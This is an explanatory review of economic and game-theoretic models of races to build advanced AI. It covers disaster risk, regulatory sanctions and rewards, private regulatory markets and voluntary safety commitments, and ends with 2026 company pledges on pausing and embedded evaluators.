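Economists have studied patent races since the 1970s. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) modelled races in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this work covers pre-emption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of firms that fall behind.

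A small example shows how effort depends on position in the race. Two developers each need to complete two steps, and the first to finish gets a prize worth 1. Each developer completes steps at random times, chooses its average rate of x steps per month, and pays x²/2 per month for the effort. We find the best rates by working backwards from the last step.

In a second version, developers speed up by cutting safety instead of spending money. A safe developer completes one step per month on average. It can raise this rate to 1 + u, but then causes disasters at a rate of 1.5u² per month. A disaster ends the race and leaves both developers with nothing.

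| Position | Effort (x) when speed costs money | Extra speed (u) when speed costs safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both two steps from the finish | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Leader, one step away, rival two | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Laggard, two steps away, rival one | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Both one step from the finish | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Competition is fiercest in both versions when the developers are level and one step from the finish, because the next step decides the winner. When one developer is ahead, the laggard partly gives up if speed costs money, as the patent literature would suggest, but takes the greater risk if speed means less safety. This is because a disaster destroys whatever a developer still expects to win, which is 0.62 for the leader but only 0.19 for the laggard. People playing the race game in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also chose unsafe work more often when they were behind.

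Adding a step makes developers more careful at the start but does not make this race safer overall. The chance that it ends in disaster is 20% if each developer needs one step and 23% if each needs two. The risk per month is much lower in the longer race, but developers who begin cautiously still have to complete the final stage.

Han and colleagues' model cannot produce a rush at the end of the race. When the race continues after each round with a fixed probability, the expected number of rounds left never changes. Their three strategies also do not depend on which developer is ahead. A regulator who relied on this model might relax the rules in a long race and fail to tighten them again in its last stage.

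### Time to learn

A race can also be dangerous because it leaves too little time to understand the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn as they wait. Each has one of three levels of knowledge, and in every period a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version carries a higher risk of disaster, unless the state has reached the top level of knowledge, where there is no risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, its enmity toward the other state, which is below 1.

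Suppose both states are at the second level. If they wait, one of them will eventually win safely, so each expects to lose e/2. A state that tries the weaker version now may win immediately, but it may also cause a disaster. Waiting is worthwhile for both only if

e × (chance that an attempt settles the race) ≤ 2 × (chance that an attempt causes a disaster)

where a win or a disaster settles the race. With an enmity of 0.3 and a disaster risk of 1%, a state will gamble if an attempt has more than about a 7% chance of settling the race.

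A state that has fallen behind deploys its less advanced technology at once if enmity is high and that technology has a good chance of winning. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can then build something equally powerful with less risk. If either condition fails, the state waits, and the danger rises once it draws level with its rival. Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where the weaker version of the technology carries a low risk, the most powerful version carries an intermediate risk, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough, so the pace of learning has no simple effect.

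They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Neither state deploys anything while the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If safety research lowers that risk to 16%, both states deploy that version at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the states are already taking the maximum risk. These results assume that states settle on the safest equilibrium, so real races could be worse.

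Calendar time has a more direct effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence between two equal players. The probability that the technology is safe after a time τ is

1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the rate at which people learn to make it safe. At a rate of 10% a year, this probability is 18% after two years and 86% after twenty. Short races are then dangerous however large the prize is compared with market income. But λ is fixed in the model, so developers who neglect safety research learn as fast as anyone else. If learning depended on that research, a long race run carelessly might be no safer than a short one.

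In Stafford and colleagues' model, reducing enmity is the most reliable way for regulators to lower the risk, since it never raises the risk in the safest equilibrium. Helping a laggard catch up may raise or lower the risk. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay out of the dangerous race. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for leadership are high, it works only for certain gaps between the leader and the laggard.

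### Races without a finish line

Fudenberg returned to races in 2026 with Koh, in a model where neither firm ever wins. Each of the two firms can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

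In the simplest case, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety research. If λ is below this difference, both firms earn more by racing, and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. Between these limits, permanent racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.

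| Speed of safety research (g) | Racing is the only one of the two equilibria below | Both are equilibria | Pacing is the only one of the two above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

The table gives λ for α = 2 and β = 1. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. When the risk rises with capability's lead over safety, patient firms are also more likely to hold back because they care more about the greater dangers later.

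In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's endless race, the firms face a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Han and colleagues' short race has a range in which both firms would prefer the safe pace but cannot sustain it. The endless race has no such range, because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up and can respond. It is closer to Han and colleagues' long race, in which retaliation is effective.

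Secrecy weakens this restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that firms see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, some time after developing it. In the middle range, provided the disaster rate always stays below the upper limit, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. A long delay lets one firm build a large lead before the other notices.

This favours openness about capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues warn that openness can increase the danger. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how far to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the same information to respond when a rival speeds up. A rule requiring developers to disclose their progress is therefore more likely to help if it comes early enough for them to react to one another.

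### When developers determine the length of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treats the length of the race as a result of developers' choices. In the model, three AI labs each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys what all three stood to gain.

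Racing labs cover this distance in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Going slower helps because it gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, and a year of safety research reduces the danger at each later stage by almost two-thirds. Without this learning, going slower could increase the risk by prolonging exposure to dangerous systems.

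Most of the excess speed comes from the contest for the prize. Without the contest, labs would still go somewhat too fast, because each counts only its own share of the losses from a disaster. Gan finds that removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the difference in disaster risk between racing and the common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% when it is 25%. Dealing with the shared losses first would make both figures smaller.

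Each lab races harder when it has more competitors. Gan also cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In this model, setting a common pace reduces the risk from racing much more than requiring more safety research does. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

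The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the speed in that scenario, so the model explains that speed but does not predict it. No contest strength produces the assumed research share if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs race even faster when that period is shorter, so this result does not mean that shorter races are safe.

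The common rule is also extreme, since Gan's formula implies that a 69-month transition requires each lab to limit capability research to about 0.06% of its computing power. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a moderate limit adds little delay. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% extends the race only from 18 to 22 months.

### The models compared

Of the models below, only Han and colleagues' gives a reason to encourage risk-taking in long races that developers would otherwise run safely.

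| Model | What time means | What drives risk | Are short races the dangerous ones? | Implication for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Rounds over which the prize is spread | Prize per round compared with market income | Yes, at intermediate disaster risks | Restrain risk in some short races, encourage it in some long ones |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, since teams decide once | Close rivals, enmity, gains from skimping on safety | No answer | Reduce enmity, merge teams, take care over what rivals learn |
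| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Stage of research, through decisiveness | Small leads that decide the race | The final stage is, in a race of any length | Encourage openness early, be cautious about it late |
| Two-step example with safety cuts | Steps left to the finish | A level contest near the end, or a laggard with little to lose | Per month, yes, but not over the whole race | Tighten rules as the finish approaches and watch laggards |
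| Stafford and colleagues | Chances to learn before deploying | Enmity, and laggards able to win by gambling | Only if states deploy before they have learned enough | Reduce enmity, and expect small safety gains to backfire at times |
| Fudenberg and Koh | An endless race against safety research | Slow safety research, impatience, hidden progress | No finish line, but impatience favours racing | Speed up safety research and make progress visible |
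| Gan | Months that labs take, given their choices | The contest for the prize, and losses that fall on rivals | Yes, if safety knowledge grows with time | Set a common pace as well as safety requirements |

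## Penalties and rewards when the regulator does not know the risk

The right rule for a short race depends on the setback probability and the speed advantage. Both are hardest to estimate at the start, when there is still time to act. David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and that by then it is difficult to control. In their paper on commitments, Han and colleagues use this Collingridge dilemma to explain why a regulator can't simply punish unsafe work where it does harm and allow it elsewhere.

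### One rule for two possible risks

In a simple case, the payoffs from Han and colleagues can be used to calculate how confident a regulator should be before it acts, though they do not do this calculation themselves. Suppose a regulator must choose one rule for a 100-round race without knowing whether the setback probability is 0.1 or 0.6. The regulator can make everyone follow the precautions or leave developers alone. If left alone, they all work unsafely at either probability. Each entry is one developer's payoff per round.

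| Rule | Risk is 0.1 | Risk is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Require precautions | 51 | 51 |
| Leave developers alone | 69.3 | 30.8 |

Requiring precautions costs each developer 18.3 per round if the risk is 0.1, and failing to require them costs 20.2 if it is 0.6. Let q be the probability that the regulator gives to the higher risk. Leaving developers alone then earns them 69.3 − 38.5q on average, which is less than 51 when

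q > 18.3/38.5 ≈ 0.48

The regulator should therefore require precautions if it thinks the higher risk is more than about 48% likely. If the two risks are equally likely, the choice of rule hardly matters, since developers can expect 51 with precautions and 50 without. Finding out the risk first would help much more, because the regulator would then always choose the right rule and developers could expect 60.

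Harm to outsiders makes a strict rule easier to justify. If a disaster harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, unsafe work is worth 61.6 at the lower risk and −15.4 at the higher risk, and the break-even probability falls to 14%.

The answer also changes if the higher risk is 0.9 instead of 0.6. If the industry is unsafe throughout the race, each developer then earns only 7.7 per round, and the regulator should require precautions once it thinks the higher risk is about 30% likely.

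### Sanctions that slow offenders down

In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let developers sanction one another without prior agreement. They add a strategy that is always safe and sanctions any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. The sanction slows the rival by a fixed amount and also slows the punisher. For example, a developer might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

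Suppose first that the sanction costs both developers the same amount of speed, x. If x is smaller than the speed advantage s, the unsafe developer still wins, but it now needs

r = (W − x)/(s − x)

rounds, because the sanction starts in the second round. When the prize is large, the punishing strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe work if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

The paper states that a smaller r makes this condition easier to meet, but both the formula and the paper's advice to punish as hard as possible imply the opposite. The next table applies the formula to a 100-round race with a speed advantage of 1.5.

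| Speed each developer loses (x) | Unsafe developer's speed afterwards | Rounds it needs | Punishing strategy is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | 0 | never finishes | 0.33 |

In the last row, the sanction stops both developers and nobody wins the prize. Only races between two developers of the same kind then have a substantial payoff, so the punishing strategy is risk-dominant under the same condition that makes safety collectively preferred. It is risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

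Such a costly sanction achieves far less than risk dominance suggests. A lone punisher in an unsafe industry stops itself along with every rival and loses 1 per round, while the others earn almost as much as before from racing each other. If punishers take over, they have nobody left to punish, so safe developers who never punish do equally well and can spread by chance. Unsafe developers then return. With a setback probability of 0.6 and the paper's weak selection (β = 0.01), Han and colleagues' formulas imply that the industry would still be unsafe about 99% of the time.

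A sanction is far more effective when it slows the punisher much less than the offender. In their paper on commitments, Han and colleagues use an example in which the punisher's speed falls by 0.3 and the offender's by 1. From the second round on, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize. Its payoff averages 71.5 per round against an unsafe rival, compared with 51 against a safe one.

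The same sanction also eliminates unsafe work that developers would be better off keeping, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. When the setback probability is 0.1, unsafe developers earn 69.3 from racing each other, but a punisher earns 71.5 from racing one of them. Punishers therefore spread, but once they have replaced the unsafe developers, they earn only 51.

### Rewards for safe developers

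Han and colleagues also study a safe developer that rewards safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff, for example. The reward increases the rival's speed by g and costs the giver k of its own speed. For a large prize, this strategy is risk-dominant over unsafe work when

p_r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s)

Rewarding therefore helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. In one of the paper's examples, the recipient gains 3 and the giver loses 1.5. Two developers who reward each other then move at 2.5 times the normal safe speed, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

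But rewarding is easy to exploit. A safe developer that gives no rewards can accept a rewarder's help, overtake it and win the whole prize, averaging 401 per round while the rewarder averages 1. Rewarders therefore disappear almost as soon as they have replaced unsafe developers, and the non-rewarding safe developers that replace them are again vulnerable to unsafe ones.

The next table compares rewards with the two sanctions. Han and colleagues show their results as colour maps, and the shares in the table follow from their formulas for 100 developers with β = 0.01. Each population contains developers who are always safe, developers who are always unsafe and developers who use the reward or sanction being compared.

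| Measure | Unsafe share, risk 0.1 | Unsafe share, risk 0.6 | Unsafe share, risk 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cheap sanction | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Sanction that stops both developers | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Reward of 3 at a cost of 1.5 | 100% | over 99% | 84% |

The cheap sanction has almost the same effect as a rule requiring everyone to be safe. It raises average earnings from 30.8 to about 50 when the risk is 0.6, but lowers them from 69.3 to about 53 when the risk is 0.1.

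Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, because rewards do not suppress useful risk-taking. They prefer sanctions where a high risk is clear early on, and suggest that new aircraft models, medical products and biotechnology may be such cases. In the table, however, rewards barely change what developers do, so they do no harm at a risk of 0.1 and little good at 0.6. A regulator that relies on them in practice leaves developers alone, which in the earlier example is right only if the higher risk is less than about 48% likely.

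The paper also treats unsafe work as the best outcome in the innovation zone, but with rewards this efficient, two developers who reward each other earn 126 each per round, compared with 69.3 from unsafe work. When Han and colleagues include punishers and rewarders in the same population, the punishers prevail because they accept rewards and give none. An outside body that paid for the rewards, or stopped developers from accepting them without giving any, might therefore achieve more than developers can by themselves.

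### Acting on a few well-connected developers

These results assume that every developer competes with all the others. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated races on networks and found that short races on a regular grid turn out almost exactly as in the standard model. They also used two kinds of network with hubs, in one of which a developer's rivals are also likely to compete with each other.

On both networks with hubs, developers in short races act safely over a much wider range of risks than in the standard model, especially where rivals form clusters. The dilemma zone is smaller but still exists.

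The payoffs may explain why hubs make such a difference. Once its neighbours have copied it, a safe hub earns 51 per round from each of them. An unsafe hub earns about 38 from each when the risk is 0.5, but about 69 when the risk is 0.1. A hub's earnings depend on the behaviour its neighbours copy from it, which brings its interests closer to those of the group.

When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers permanently safe in a short race with a setback probability of 0.5, unsafe work fell sharply across the network, and most of the improvement came from those developers. When the probability was 0.1, unsafe work declined much more gradually. A regulator who doesn't know the risk could therefore begin with a few prominent developers and lose less if the risk turned out to be low. Giving permanently safe developers extra money or speed did not make up for having too few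 of them.

But the regulator would need to be sure the race was short, since one permanently safe hub can stop beneficial risk-taking in a long race. It would also need to know that developers copy whoever has the largest total earnings, because hubs make little difference if developers compare earnings per rival instead.

### Giving regulators a reason to look

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators' own incentives to the race model to study regulatory markets, which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. In such a market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must use one of them.

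A regulator in this model can invest in good detection, which leaves it with a loss of 1 per company but lets it catch unsafe work with probability 0.6. Otherwise it breaks even and catches nobody. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they choose how to work. A company caught working unsafely must slow to half the speed of a safe one and will probably lose the prize. In Han and colleagues' original short-race model, a company that was caught kept its speed, and detection had almost no effect.

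Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards them only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" incentive, every regulator gets the payment but must return it if the government later finds unsafe work that the regulator missed. The next table gives a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good detection | Bounty, no detection | Vigilant, good detection | Vigilant, no detection |
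|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if detection is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties fail because good detection deters the offences that regulators are paid for catching. Regulators then stop investing in detection, and companies go back to unsafe work. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. It still allows some complacency, since a regulator overseeing companies that are always safe earns more without good detection.

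The regulator's uncertainty about risk matters in the bottom row. If unsafe work is so profitable that companies continue it even under good detection, regulators lose money by investing, so they stop. Bova and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard, because such companies are often in the innovation zone, where punishing them would reduce welfare. A government agency that always maintained the same detection rate would eliminate the dilemma zone but cause much more over-regulation.

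This safeguard depends only on whether deterrence works, not on the danger to society, so regulators would also give up on a technology that was very profitable for companies and very harmful to everyone else. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and they consider larger payments and higher detection rates justified. The government also needs enough expertise to discover what private regulators miss, so it cannot leave all the monitoring to them.

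The detection rate also has to be about right. In the model, a rate of about 0.6 brings companies' choices closest to what is collectively preferred, while a much higher rate makes them act safely even where taking risks would be better. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance what rate private regulators would achieve.

### Trust, weak rules and the cost of precautions

Users can also give regulators a reason to do their job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users, developers and regulators who adapt to one another, and finds that trustworthy AI requires regulators to benefit from regulating well. Governments can reward good regulators, which leads to some trustworthy development if the technology isn't too risky for users. Or users can choose to trust AI only when its regulators are effective, which works as long as regulation doesn't cost too much. In *Do LLMs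 trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators earn more when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. Such regulators would have less reason to over-regulate, but also less reason to publicise a danger that users had not noticed.

A user boycott would reduce an unsafe developer's payoff far more in a long race than in a short one. If users refused to buy anything from an unsafe developer in a 100-round race with a setback probability of 0.6, its payoff against a safe rival would fall only from 61 to 60 per round, still more than the 51 from working safely. In a race of a million rounds, the same boycott would remove nearly all of its payoff. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list the absence of users and institutions among the main gaps in existing race models.

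Weak safety rules, which a regulator unsure of the risk might choose as a compromise, can make AI less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) argue this in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, using a model in which one company builds a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. If the minimum requirements are badly designed, the first company can cut its safety work and rely on the work the second is legally required to do. Better-designed requirements improve safety and can leave both companies better off.

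Over-regulation is a danger only to the extent that precautions slow developers down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that regulation need not sacrifice innovation. It cites the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental standards can trigger innovation worth more than the cost of compliance. If precautions slowed AI developers only slightly, the innovation zone would be small. However, the paper's evidence comes mostly from other industries, and one survey it presents as early data on AI regulation is about investors in digital assets.

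### Rules that change as the regulator learns

A regulator can change its rule during the race. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who is still learning about a technology's dangers and doesn't know what companies have already discovered. An adaptive quota, which changes as the regulator learns, then gives the best guarantee against a bad outcome. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reaches a similar conclusion when people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from limiting how fast companies may scale up the technology and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. This is also the only such policy that a regulator would not later want to abandon.

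Even a regulator who knows the risk may not know how quickly safety research can reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a government that wants to limit the risk of losing control of AI to roughly 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. At the assumed rate of progress, an AI lab would need about 17 months to make it safe enough, even if it used all its computing power for safety research. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the lab has 30 months if it is delayed by a year. The government can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

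Gan proposes that the lab do only safety research at first and then develop AI at its usual pace. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the lab can later follow its original development schedule with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. The lab can keep both promises under a version of this plan if safety research is about 70% as productive as assumed. The plan then reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

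If safety research turns out to be less productive than that, the government may have to give up one of its promises. A ceiling on risk would then mean a longer delay, whereas a rule that fixes how labs divide their computing power would keep the dates unchanged but increase the risk. The ceiling also requires outside assessors to measure the monthly risk, which a regulator facing the Collingridge dilemma cannot yet do.

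## Safety commitments and why they are hard to keep

A regulator could let developers choose whether to promise safety and punish only those who break the promise, rather than impose one rule on every developer. Han and colleagues modelled such agreements in their 2021 paper on commitments and found that the agreements reduce unsafe work where it harms developers as a group, without reducing it where it benefits them. The agreements work only if developers have a reason to keep their promises.

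### When a promise needs a penalty

In the 100-round race with a setback probability of 0.6, two developers would both gain from agreeing to be safe, but each could then raise its payoff from 51 to 61 per round by breaking the agreement. Both know this, so neither can rely on the other's promise alone. This commitment problem arises where the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement solves the problem only if a developer that breaks it loses more than the 10 per round it gains. If inspections reveal only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 20 per round.

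When the probability of a setback is 0.7, the race is a coordination game, and a developer does not benefit from breaking its promise to a safe rival. Reliable evidence that the rival is following the precautions would then be enough for the developer to keep its promise without a penalty.

Inspections could therefore keep both developers safe at 0.7 without any sanction. At 0.6, an inspector could only tell a developer that its rival had cheated when it was too late for the developer to win back the prize.

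### The offer and the five strategies

In Han and colleagues' model, each developer decides before the race whether to offer to be safe in every round. An agreement takes effect only if both developers make the offer. A developer that refuses can work unsafely without penalty, but one that signs and then works unsafely may face a sanction that slows it down. Making the offer slightly lowers a developer's payoff in each round, because committing means giving up other options.

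The model has five strategies. The names in the table are descriptive labels for the abbreviations in the paper.

| Strategy | Offers to sign | With an agreement | Without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing signer | Yes | Safe, and sanctions a rival that breaks its word | Unsafe |
| Loyal signer | Yes | Safe, but never sanctions anyone | Unsafe |
| False signer | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
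| Honest risk-taker | No | Does not arise | Unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Does not arise | Safe |

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers in the 100-round race, with the usual values and fairly strong selection (β = 1). In one version, a sanction reduces the offender's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. In the other, it reduces both by 1.

### Why developers sign only where safety pays

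The next table gives each developer's payoff per round, before the cost of committing.

| Pair | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signers who keep their word | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A signer and an honest risk-taker | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
| Two honest risk-takers | 69.3 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

A signer loses nothing when it meets an honest risk-taker, because they make no agreement and both work unsafely. The two strategies' payoffs differ only when signers meet each other. If two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, signers spread, and if they earn less, honest risk-takers spread.

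Given these payoffs, and ignoring the cost of committing, signing is risk-dominant over honest risk-taking above the same threshold at which safety is collectively preferred, which is 0.34 for this race. Without agreements or sanctions, developers act safely only above 0.78.

When the probability of a setback is 0.1, two signers earn 18.3 less per round than two risk-takers, so agreements disappear and the useful risk-taking continues. Sanctioning all unsafe work, at little loss to the punisher's own payoff, would suppress this risk-taking, but under the voluntary scheme punishers may not sanction a developer that never signed.

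The simulations match this reasoning. Honest risk-takers dominate at low risks, punishing signers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe outsiders in its upper part and in the compliance zone. An industry made up entirely of any one safe strategy takes no risks, so it doesn't matter for safety which of them prevails. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with selection ten times weaker and ten times stronger.

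The cost of committing makes agreements harder to start. Suppose the cost is 1 per round, the setback probability is 0.6, and a signer pays even when its rival refuses. A lone signer among honest risk-takers then earns slightly less than they do, but signers earn more once six of the 100 developers sign. Signing stays risk-dominant until the cost reaches about 10 per round.

### How false signers get in and out

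At a setback probability of 0.6, a false signer earns 61 per round against a loyal signer, compared with 51 for keeping its word. Against a punishing signer whose sanction slows the false signer more than itself, the false signer loses the race and earns less than 2. If the sanction slows both developers equally, the punisher stops and the false signer still wins, but so slowly that it earns only about 22. In both cases, the false signer would earn more by keeping its word to the punisher.

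Loyal signers weaken this protection. As long as nobody cheats, they earn as much as punishing signers and can replace them by chance, which lets false signers spread. If sanctioning only slightly lowers a punisher's own payoff, punishers return easily because they win their races against false signers. If it lowers that payoff a lot, a punisher loses about 1 per round against each false signer and cannot return directly.

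Honest risk-takers can also help a population move from false signers back to punishing signers. They earn as much as false signers earn from one another and avoid the cost of committing, so they can replace the false signers. Punishing signers can then replace the honest risk-takers because they lose almost nothing against them. The freedom to refuse an agreement therefore helps in the dilemma zone as well as in the innovation zone. At a setback probability of 0.6, Han and colleagues find less unsafe work with agreements than with punishment alone, for most strengths and costs of the sanction.

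An institution such as the European Union could also enforce agreements, so that no developer is set back by punishing another. When a developer signs an agreement and breaks it, the institution reduces that developer's speed by 0.5 or 1. The results are similar to those when developers punish each other, although the weaker sanction works less well in the dilemma zone.

A larger speed advantage requires a larger sanction. At the usual advantage of 1.5, a cut of 0.5 slows a false signer to the speed of a safe developer. If unsafe developers were three times as fast as safe ones, even a cut of 1 would leave a false signer twice as fast. At a setback probability of 0.7, the false signer would earn about 61 per round against a loyal signer, so it would again benefit from cheating.

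### Where the agreements could fail

Han and colleagues assume that a punisher notices a breach after one round and can always slow the offender. If the breach instead stays hidden for more than 36 rounds, and the sanction is the one that burdens the punisher little, a false signer builds a large enough lead to win the prize despite being punished. But at a setback probability of 0.6, it would still earn more by keeping its word unless it could hide the breach for about 60 of the 67 rounds it needs to finish. The threat of a late sanction can therefore still deter cheating, but the sanction does little to help a developer whose rival cheats anyway.

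The model also depends on signers becoming unsafe when a rival refuses to sign. Han and colleagues found similar outcomes when loyal signers stayed safe without an agreement, but punishing signers still became unsafe in that version. If punishing signers stayed safe too, a refuser would exploit their restraint, earning 61 per round from each of them at a setback probability of 0.6, and signing would no longer spread.

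The model only covers agreements between two developers. Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. In a larger group, one refusal could prevent an agreement that requires everyone's consent. If each of five developers independently had a 90% chance of being willing to sign, all five would sign only about 59% of the time.

Voluntary agreements also serve the developers' common interest, which may differ from society's. Developers in this race refuse to sign when the probability of a setback is below 0.34, however much a disaster would harm other people. If outsiders lost as much as the developer did, safe development would be better for society whenever that probability was above 0.17. Between 0.17 and 0.34, the freedom to refuse would let developers take risks that do more harm than good.

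All these results are for short races, in which slowing a false signer can make it lose the prize. In a long race, lower speed would mainly reduce its market share, and Han and colleagues do not test whether that would be enough to deter false signing.

They contrast their scheme with the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI developers promise in advance to share much of an exceptionally large prize with society. They object that the clause would need substantial new legal mechanisms. In the race model, it would also hardly change developers' choice between safe and unsafe development, because giving away part of the prize makes winning less valuable either way. Even if the winner of the 100-round race gave away 90%, the dilemma zone would still run from 0.37 to 0.75.

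### A pledge that depended on the competition

AI companies made, changed and partly carried out several safety promises in 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets out additional safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The policy previously included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

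The original pledge applied only to Anthropic. Anyone could see that the text had changed, but the company needed no one's consent to change it, and the only likely penalty was damage to its reputation.

A pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do resembles the strategy of a safe outsider in the model, who earns almost nothing against an unsafe rival. Anthropic's revised policy makes restraint conditional on how far behind its rivals are, whereas the model's signers act safely if their rival has promised to do the same. If two companies were level and both followed such a policy, neither would be pledged to pause, even if each would have paused if the other did.

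### Promises to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down.

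Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt it too. Each promise covered only the company that made it, and neither set a limit on risk or speed. In the race model's terms, the evaluators could provide assurance but could not impose a sanction.

Within a week, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way to fund them. On the same day, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and have no other significant business with the company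 they assess. Accenture does not meet the last condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This arrangement is much closer to the original promise.

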